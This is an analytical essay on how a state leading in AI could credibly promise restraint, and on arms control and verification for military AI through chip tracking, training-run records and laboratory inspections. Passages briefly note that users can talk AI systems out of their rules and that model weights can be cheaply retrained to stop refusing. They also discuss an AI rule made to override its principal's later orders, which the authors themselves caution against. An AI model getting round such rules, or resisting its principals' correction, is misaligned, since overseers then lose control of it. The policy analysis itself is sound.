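Aligned AI would also make some sabotage harder. A project that replaced most of its staff with aligned systems would have fewer employees for a foreign agency to bribe or blackmail. If alignment held under attack, corrupted training data could not turn the system against its principal, though it might still make the system less capable. Aligned AI could also search its own company's software for flaws before an intruder found them. Attackers would have better tools too, so defenders would not necessarily win. If defenders did win, quiet, limited sabotage would fail first, leaving the saboteur with attacks on power plants and data centres, which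 are the most likely to start a war.

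## Promises of restraint by a state that leads

A state that fears an attack on its data centres could try to remove its rivals' motive for attacking by promising not to threaten their survival, however powerful its AI became. The rivals would then have to decide whether to believe the promise.

Nuclear rivals can largely do without promises of restraint, because second-strike capability makes an attack ruinous for the attacker whatever either side intends. Both superpowers explored weapons and plans for a first strike, but according to Mazarr their leaders always knew a large nuclear attack would be futile. A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would face no comparable penalty, so its rivals would depend on its goodwill unless someone could devise a substitute.

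### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest nuclear parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. It left the Soviet nuclear programme alone, sent most of its wartime soldiers home, and did not go to war when communist governments took power across Eastern Europe. It also proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

The United States never promised not to use the bomb. It enlarged its arsenal, tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in 1946 and passed a law that barred sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air instead of sending an armed convoy. He also sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. These aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, but sending them clearly hinted at a nuclear threat. Meanwhile,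 American officers were planning atomic attacks on Soviet cities.

The American atomic monopoly is weak evidence that a dominant state will hold back, because the United States was not yet dominant. It had about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. Even a ruthless American government might therefore have decided against war.

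American restraint did not reassure Stalin. Within weeks of Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, which succeeded in August 1949. He could not reach the American bomb factories, so he could only try to catch up. A state that fell behind in AI might be able to attack the leader's project as well as try to catch up, at least through software. The leading state would therefore have more reason than Truman had to look for a promise its rivals would believe.

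### Why rivals would doubt the promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could promise restraint, which they define as deciding not to "trample" any other country even with AI that would make it easy. Trampling means using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think such an advantage may well be impossible, but that rivals may fear it anyway. They reject the objection that reassurance benefits only adversaries, because it could help prevent a war with a near-equal that would severely harm the United States even if it won.

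Private companies build the most advanced American systems, but Patell and Guest direct most of their proposals at the government. The government can buy what the companies make, and rivals may not distinguish between the government and the companies. After AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

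The first difficulty with a promise of restraint is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The United States would make its promise now, while other countries can still constrain it, but would have to keep it after AI had removed those constraints. Its present conduct is therefore a poor guide to what it would do then, just as its conduct with a dozen atomic bombs was to what it would do with thousands. Fines might not deter it either, because an amount that would be ruinous today might be trivial once AI had enlarged its economy many times over. This is a version of the commitment problem in Powell's model, except that here the rising state is trying to solve it.

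Their type shift problem is that the leader's aims may change. Theories of signalling usually assume that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. But governments lose elections, and people who gain great power may come to want new things. Suppose a rival would lose 20 units by fighting now and 100 if the leader later broke its promise of restraint. The rival trusts the present American government but thinks a later one might be aggressive enough to break the promise. If the chance of that is above 20 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is greater than 20, and the rival does better to attack now.

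Solving alignment does not make a leading state's promise of restraint more credible to a rival. Alignment makes an AI system's behaviour predictable to the state that controls it, but the rival is worried about what that state will choose to do with the system.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A promise is more believable if an insincere state would lose a lot by making or breaking it. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of costly signals into four kinds. Most of the standard examples come from states that wanted to show they would fight.

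| Signal | When the state pays | Standard example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some of the cost by doing as it said | Bomb shelters, which save lives if the state does go to war |

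A leading state cannot show restraint through sunk costs in this setting. Suppose domination is worth 50 to an aggressive leading state and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would cost either of them 20. The restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive state would pay up to 70, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. It would therefore match any payment a restrained state would make, and the rival would learn nothing from the payment. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

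Tying hands can work if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain. With these numbers, it would have to lose at least 50 by attacking its rival. The rival would then not need to know whether the leader was restrained or aggressive, because neither kind would gain by attacking. Solving alignment would probably increase the loss required, since domination is worth more to a leader that can rely on the AI enforcing it.

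The usual penalty for a broken promise is anger among voters and other governments, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to hold a leading state to its word. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other governments punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. A country that could outgrow its rivals peacefully might still not want to rule them as a hated tyrant, but Patell and Guest don't expect this to be enough by itself.

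A reputation for restraint would give the leader's promise some credibility from the start and give the leader something to lose by breaking it. Recent American conduct has not built such a reputation. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, a 2026 essay from a Washington think tank that favours fewer military commitments abroad, notes that overseas raids and threats of land grabs marked the first year of the second Trump administration.

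Reducible costs look more promising because they do not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would return it only if the United States kept its word. But if the deposit came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States house many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

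The chips would serve the same purpose as cities in nuclear deterrence, as something valuable that the leading state could not protect. But a government can't replace its cities, whereas it could build more data centres at home until it no longer needed the chips abroad. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also take its deposit back by force. To prevent this, the host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack on the rival began, so that the United States would have to strike two targets at once.

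### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which are steps taken now that would make it extremely difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone later. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would not have to guess at America's current or future intentions.

A leading state could promise to keep dangerous abilities out of its AI systems, such as the ability to design weapons that would disarm a rival. If those abilities come with general scientific skill, developers would have to suppress them and might lose useful research. The restriction would also have to cover the products of research. A system that refused to plan an attack might still help to invent a cheap interceptor or a better underwater sensor, which the armed forces could use without further help from AI.

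Another version would leave the abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them for trampling, even when an operator asked. Developers already train systems to follow model specifications, which are documents that set out how they intend a system to behave. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. The United States has already pledged such respect in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China, so the AI would only be following commitments the government had made.

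Building respect for sovereignty into an AI system would be a weak safeguard today, because training often fails to produce the intended behaviour and users can talk systems out of their rules. If alignment were solved, a system whose principal wanted it to respect sovereignty would do so reliably, including when it helped to build its own successor.

But the principal can change its mind. A president who ordered an attack would no longer intend the system to follow the rule. The system could refuse only if the people who set the rule had made it obey their earlier instruction over the president's later one. Patell and Guest see a serious danger in making rules that permanent. People need to be able to correct an AI system's goals, and a method for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in a bad or malicious principle.

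If the rule is not permanent, rivals have to know whether it is still in force. A published specification does not prove that it is, because anyone with the model weights can cheaply train a system to stop refusing. Outsiders would need evidence that the systems they knew about had the rule, that nobody had since removed it, and that the United States had no powerful systems hidden elsewhere. To check the last point, they might have to track large amounts of compute inside the United States. Hardware that enforces limits on the AI running on it might help, but its designers say it could take several years to develop. Nuclear deterrence has never needed such evidence, because a government can know that its own submarines could retaliate without reading its rival's war plans.

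Even a rule that the owner can rewrite has some value if rewriting it is slow and public. Patell and Guest suggest that the government could monitor and audit any removal of the rule, let very few people use systems without it, and require a public process for changing the specification. An official who wanted to break the promise would then have to involve more people or risk discovery. Patell and Guest expect these measures to have a minor but nonzero effect.

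Congress could add a similar obstacle by insisting on a say before any first strike, though it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress about war defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems could fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit notice of it to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. Patell and Guest warn that tightening such rules specifically for AI-derived weapons might alarm rivals, who could infer that the United States was close to having them.

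The most radical proposals would build restraint into the weapons. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but those locks constrain individual officers, not the government. An active shield would have to detect attacks correctly even if its owner tried to fake one or an enemy tried to disguise one. It would also reassure nobody unless such weapons made up most of the arsenal. A simpler lock might disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace, since a missile's location is easier to determine than who started a war.

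The United States could also agree to automatic punishment, such as a switch that would cut the power to its important military data centres if it struck first. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran did not control the sanctions, but the United States would own the data centres and could build others without the switch. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

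### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

If a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, all these measures together might still not be enough. Patell and Guest are more hopeful because they think such certainty is unrealistic. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for conquest. Each doubt makes disaster seem less likely if the rival waits.

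The earlier example, in which a rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against it. If it is sure that the United States will get one, American promises have to reduce the 60 per cent to 20. If it thinks the United States has only a 50 per cent chance of getting one, the chance of being trampled is 30 per cent, and promises only have to reduce the 60 per cent to 40. If it thinks the United States has a 30 per cent chance of getting one, the chance of being trampled is 18 per cent, and it has no reason to attack even without a promise.

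If a rival expects to catch up, the leader's promise of restraint may only have to last until then. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. For a lead of that length, an escrow arrangement could be enough, or a law, even if a future Congress might repeal it.

However, a rival finds promises of this kind easiest to believe when it has least to fear. As the American lead became more obvious, the rival would have fewer doubts about that lead, and the same measures would reassure it less. Inspections could speed this up, because evidence that a powerful American system obeys a rule about sovereignty is also evidence that the system exists. A frightened government might also overestimate the danger when it is uncertain. The effect of reassurance therefore depends on what rivals believe beforehand, which nobody has measured.

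A leading state may also have little time to reassure its rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after a long period in which the superpowers developed strategic concepts, worked on diplomacy and agreed on confidence-building measures. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as weak evidence, since a state can give them whether or not it means them. But regular meetings would let American officials find out whether rivals believed the assurances, and would provide fresh evidence after each change of government. Both benefits depend on starting the meetings before the lead becomes large.

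### Limiting how much depends on the promise

Mazarr proposes a programme called Resilient Equilibrium, in which promises have a smaller part. The United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem, but he sees them as a basis for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

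The rest of Mazarr's programme would make betrayal less rewarding. Better intelligence about Chinese AI would reduce the risk of surprise, and continued investment would keep the United States from falling decisively behind. The main element is resilience, which includes protecting power grids and other infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and training people to cope with disruption. Mazarr intends resilience as an equivalent of second-strike capability. It should leave a country able to retaliate by many different means, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

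The pledge not to attack AI projects, unlike the one that Patell and Guest study, mainly binds the state that is behind, because that state has more reason to attack. China would give up sabotage while it might still work, in return for American good behaviour later, when China might no longer be able to insist on it. Chinese leaders would be foolish to accept this if they expected a sudden American breakthrough. The exchange is much fairer if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects.

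Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first in their AGI Rideout strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down. The United States could do most of this without China's trust, which is an important advantage.

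The effect of resilience depends on which state has it. If the state that is behind can protect its deterrent and its essential services, it has less to fear from the leader and less reason to attack early. But a leader that adopted the Rideout strategy would make sabotage harder for its rivals, and might have to offer them stronger assurances.

A state that leads in AI could promise to leave its rivals' nuclear forces alone. Brundage observes that the United States and China would each, on the whole, prefer the other's nuclear forces to be secure against interference. The leading state could act on that preference by not building the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. Rivals could check whether it had built them, but probably not whether its AI had found a flaw in their command network.

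## Arms control when military and civilian AI look alike

A leading state's promise to leave its rivals' nuclear forces alone would be more credible in a treaty with inspections. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026. Its rules show what properties a weapon must have before negotiators can limit it.

### How New START worked

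The treaty limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers equipped for nuclear weapons, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The warhead count included every warhead actually on a deployed missile, but only one per bomber, however many it could carry, and none in storage. These rules made the inspectors' work easier. Bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would find none to count, and a stored warhead is small enough to hide in almost any bunker. Both countries met the limits by February 2018, according to NTI's *New START Fact Sheet* (2021).

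The United States and Russia each used their own satellites to watch the other's silos, ports and airfields. They also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, they shared flight data from up to five missile launches a year and allowed 18 on-site inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes one type of inspection, in which inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

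A few random checks can deter a good deal of cheating. If one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would learn little else about the host's armed forces.

Satellites could not replace New START's on-site inspections, because satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the US State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads during 2024. Russia had been close to that limit when it last supplied data, and it no longer admitted inspectors.

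When New START expired, the United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding not to do anything drastic for six months, according to Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has a much smaller arsenal and resists joining, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to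 Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Missiles were no harder to count in 2026 than in 2011. A weapon's properties affect whether governments can limit it, but governments also have to want a limit. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can create openings for agreements between enemies (summarised in New Books Network, 2026). AI poses a more basic problem because even governments that wanted a treaty might find nothing suitable to count.

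### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited many of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of a technology to explain why arms control succeeds or fails. Distinguishability is how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states build and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between uses. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high.

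Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, with little difficulty over civilian rockets | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: limits, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

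They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Rockets and satellites are their most useful examples, because both moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first missile limits.

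The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but required no inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise one. By the late 1970s, arms control in space had become harder, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove the shuttle was harmless. Close inspection of spacecraft would have exposed military and commercial secrets, and three rounds of talks failed.

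Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and a 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Röhrlich's history also describes disputes over where the line lay. States nevertheless accepted IAEA safeguards because nuclear plants are isolated from most other activities, so inspecting one reveals almost nothing about the rest of a country's military or economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention any danger to secrets outside the nuclear industry.

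Military AI is likely to be hard to tell apart from civilian AI, and AI is likely to be used almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe expect any sign that a system is military to lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would refuse, because the same software would also run in other weapons and in commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face insurmountable challenges.

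AI could also weaken treaties on other weapons. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe point out that a warship without a crew needs no living quarters. A cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could therefore look like any other cargo ship. They expect armed forces to convert some civilian systems, such as drones, to military use within hours instead of months.

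The evidence is too thin to call the problem insurmountable. AI is not among the 24 technologies, because the study leaves out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states had little to gain from limiting these, so the lack of treaties on them is weak evidence about whether inspections could work. Only five of the 29 cases are in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, led to a treaty, though a poorly verified one. The study also excludes components such as microprocessors, which inspectors would probably try to count under an AI treaty.

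### How much an inspector may see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman use a formal model to work out how much monitoring a treaty needs and how much it can bear. One state might secretly build a weapon, and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G what the new weapon would gain the cheat compared with having no treaty. Let S be the value the treaty saves by preventing war or an arms race, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes the programme. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a treaty can deter cheating if

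[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left-hand side is the cheat's expected loss, assuming the other state offers it the whole saving as a reward for keeping the treaty. The cheat loses that reward if its programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if monitoring exposes the programme first. Suppose λ is 0.2, k is 1, G is 40 and S is 10. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 7 and an expected loss of 2 + 8τ, so monitoring must have at least a 62.5 per cent chance of exposing the programme to deter cheating.

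If satellites and spies can provide enough monitoring, the treaty needs no inspections. Otherwise the state has to admit inspectors, who may learn things that would help its rival in a war. Above some level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the treaty. If detecting cheating requires more openness than that, no amount of inspection is both sufficient and safe. According to Coe and Vaynman, without this danger a treaty would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would make secret arming as visible as open arming, so the treaty would leave neither side worse off.

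Iraq had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince other governments that he was hiding weapons and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers in that period managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count from outside.

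The more a state could gain by cheating, the more monitoring an AI treaty would need. If that gain, G, is 10 instead of 40, cheating brings an expected gain of 1 and an expected loss of at least 2, so it is not worthwhile even with no monitoring. This may be the case if AI's military value grows gradually, as Kahn and Horowitz expect. If a secret project could win a decisive strategic advantage, G would be enormous, especially if the system were reliably aligned, and the treaty would need nearly perfect monitoring.

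### What checks on chips can establish

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful because it focuses on hardware. Developing frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count even if they cannot interpret the software. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty could become about as difficult as checking nuclear treaties was. The preparation is considerable, since governments would need secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the work done on them, and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

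*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty of this kind. The treaty would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using existing AI, by capping the size of training runs and tracking the chips that could carry them out. Fear of misaligned AI is one of the main reasons for the proposal, but inspectors could count chips the same way if AI were aligned.

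Inspectors would first have to establish how many chips exist. They could compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden ones. The accounts would have to be very accurate. Suppose a large training run takes 10^26 calculations, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 a second but averages 40 per cent of that. A thousand hidden chips would need about eight years. But if a country had a million chips and inspectors lost track of 3 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 could finish the run in 97 days. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold, even a thousand chips would need less than ten months.

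A trusted computer could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device. It also does not show what the chip is doing.

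Measuring a training run requires records from the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would have to provide a record of the run that accounts for the snapshots, and inspectors could test that record by repeating parts of the run. This could show how much computation went into a declared model. The amount of computation would be a poor guide to the model's abilities, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

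Inspectors could also try to tell whether a data centre is training models or running finished ones. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results every few seconds, whereas a finished model can answer a customer using far fewer. A treaty could therefore limit the connections between a data centre's chips to prevent large training runs. But this distinction is getting weaker. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, which means much of the work consists of running the model. A data centre that only runs models can also produce data for training another model elsewhere.

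None of these methods shows what an AI system is for. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with a check under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz observe that AI has no comparable physical measurement, and that methods for reading a model's internal workings are still too immature to settle a dispute.

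An aligned system serves whatever purpose its principal gives it, and the principal can change that purpose with a one-sentence instruction. The same model weights could schedule hospital operations in the morning and choose bombing targets in the afternoon. Better inspection methods might reveal that a misaligned system had a dangerous goal of its own, but even an inspector who understood an aligned system's weights perfectly would not know what its principal planned to ask next.

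### Inspecting whole laboratories

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja say governments do not have to wait for new verification technology. They propose that the United States and China put inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already collect much of this information, often including recordings of employees' screens and keystrokes. AI systems could help search it for violations.

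Inspectors with this access could enforce detailed rules. To prevent AI from automating its own development, they could examine the jobs that used the most compute, limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, and stop agents from starting training runs. They could also control post-training, in which developers improve a model's skills after its initial training. Since they would see the training data, they could allow work on medicine, for example, while blocking a general increase in ability. They would need chip counts only to find undeclared laboratories.

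The proposal answers the technical objection well, because a state might fake the signals from a chip but would find it much harder to fool people who could question engineers and compare their answers with months of records. Pressure for some form of verification is also growing. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call.

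But whole-laboratory inspection would expose almost everything. Choussat and Khoja compare it to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors saw a few covered objects, whereas laboratory inspectors would see the company's methods, its plans and the weak points in its security. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival states can steal such secrets anyway. That reduces the harm from inspections but does not remove it, because a thief gets only some of the secrets and may not understand them, while an inspector could read the whole archive and ask the people who wrote it to explain it. A state that was ahead would give away much of its lead, and one that feared sabotage would show its rival where to strike.

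Inspections would also be riskier for some countries than for others. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be safer for a country with a free press and privately owned sites, since outsiders already know more about it and private sites hold fewer state secrets. By that reasoning, China would find inspections harder to accept than the United States would, although American companies might have more trade secrets to lose. Neither government would be likely to open its military AI projects to inspectors, so a state could move forbidden work from a company to a military base.

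Solving alignment could allow inspections to expose fewer secrets. An aligned AI inspector could read everything in a laboratory, report only whether it had found a violation, and then delete what it had read, which a human inspector cannot do. But both governments would have to be sure that the inspector would follow the treaty and not orders from one of them. They would need to jointly examine its weights and instructions and run it on hardware that neither could secretly alter. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding found a similar difficulty in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. More complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because working on them together exposed sensitive information.

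Solving alignment would also weaken the case for inspections. Choussat and Khoja hope that shared dangers would persuade both governments to accept inspections, and loss of control is one of those dangers. The governments might prefer to deal with the others, such as terrorism and mass unemployment, without opening their laboratories to a rival.

### Limits on training and limits on use

Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Under a ban on producing fissile material, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning the material into weapons would be much harder to check, because the work is small and quick and could take place at many military bases. Similarly, training a frontier AI model takes a large data centre and usually weeks or months, while giving a finished model a military task takes only an instruction. A treaty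 on training is therefore much easier to verify than one on use.

A cap on training, unlike a ban on fissile material, would hold back medicine and industry as well as weapons. It would also not affect the models states already had, for which they could keep finding military uses for years.

A limit on how AI is used would target the danger without restricting civilian benefits. For example, nuclear powers could promise not to use AI to search for each other's missile submarines. But a system that analyses satellite images for oceanographers or fishing fleets could do the same for a navy, and outsiders would not see the difference.

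For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour whose effects others can see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. A similar rule could forbid AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, though the victim would still have to identify the attacker. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states could respond only after the damage was done. That delay may be tolerable for an attack on a power grid, but not for a disarming nuclear strike, which would leave the victim few weapons to retaliate with.

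States might try to prevent such a strike by limiting the hardware it needs, although not all of that hardware is easy to count. Missiles and submarines are still conspicuous, but radar satellites have many civilian uses, and a fleet of interceptors in orbit could look much like a commercial satellite network. The history of anti-satellite talks suggests that negotiators would struggle to agree on which spacecraft were weapons.

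### A cartel that marks military systems

In a 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose that states try to change AI's properties instead of accepting them. An "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies would let its members compete in AI but require them to keep military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. The members would build a cryptographic mark into every military system and might run these systems on special chips or isolated networks. Military systems would also have to record their reasoning in a form that auditors could follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from its members.

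The proposal draws on the history of rockets. Armed forces put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies wanted rockets that could lift heavier loads. The resulting difference later made treaties possible, although it was not meant to help arms inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think leading AI powers could deliberately create a similar difference between military and civilian AI. These countries would benefit because they could show their military strength without exaggerating or hiding it, and could still negotiate limits later.

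Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified wood sells at a higher price, for instance, and American chemical companies supported inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are large buyers of AI and could refuse to buy unmarked military systems.

The main weakness of marking military AI is that a mark identifies only the systems that a state admits are military. If a general-purpose model can plan an attack without modification, an army can use the unmarked civilian version. Armed forces had their own reasons to put missiles in silos, but they have good reasons to keep using commercial AI, which is often cheaper and more advanced. They already separate some AI for secrecy. In 2024 Anthropic put its Claude model on a top-secret American government network to help officials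 assess nuclear risks. But only the network was special, and secrecy makes it harder for a rival's inspectors to see what the system does.

Marks would work better on weapons that contain AI than on AI itself. An inspector could examine a missile's guidance computer and check that it had the required chip. A state could still fit civilian drones with unmarked systems, but doing so on a large scale would risk discovery. The cartel would therefore help states limit conventional weapons by treaty, as Vaynman and Volpe intend, but it would not help them find a general-purpose system that works out how to defeat a rival's nuclear forces.

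They also set three demanding conditions. Being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its rivals, blurring the line between military and civilian systems must not bring a large or lasting advantage, and the rules must not expose company secrets if doing so could weaken a member. They think the first condition is likely to hold because they expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. If it does not hold, a state about to gain a decisive lead would have a strong reason to leave its most important system unmarked.

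## Nonproliferation when the product can be copied

Treaties between the leading AI powers would not stop other countries or private groups from acquiring the same technology. Nonproliferation efforts aim to prevent this with nuclear weapons, and they have gone better than many people once feared. Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, only nine states have the bomb and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built one. This is partly due to governments, but the physics of the bomb also made its spread much easier to prevent.

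### Why inspectors can keep track of bomb material

The core of a nuclear weapon is plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (U-235). Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent U-235, and almost all the rest is a heavier isotope that cannot sustain an explosion. The two isotopes are chemically alike and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent, so a state usually separates them by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

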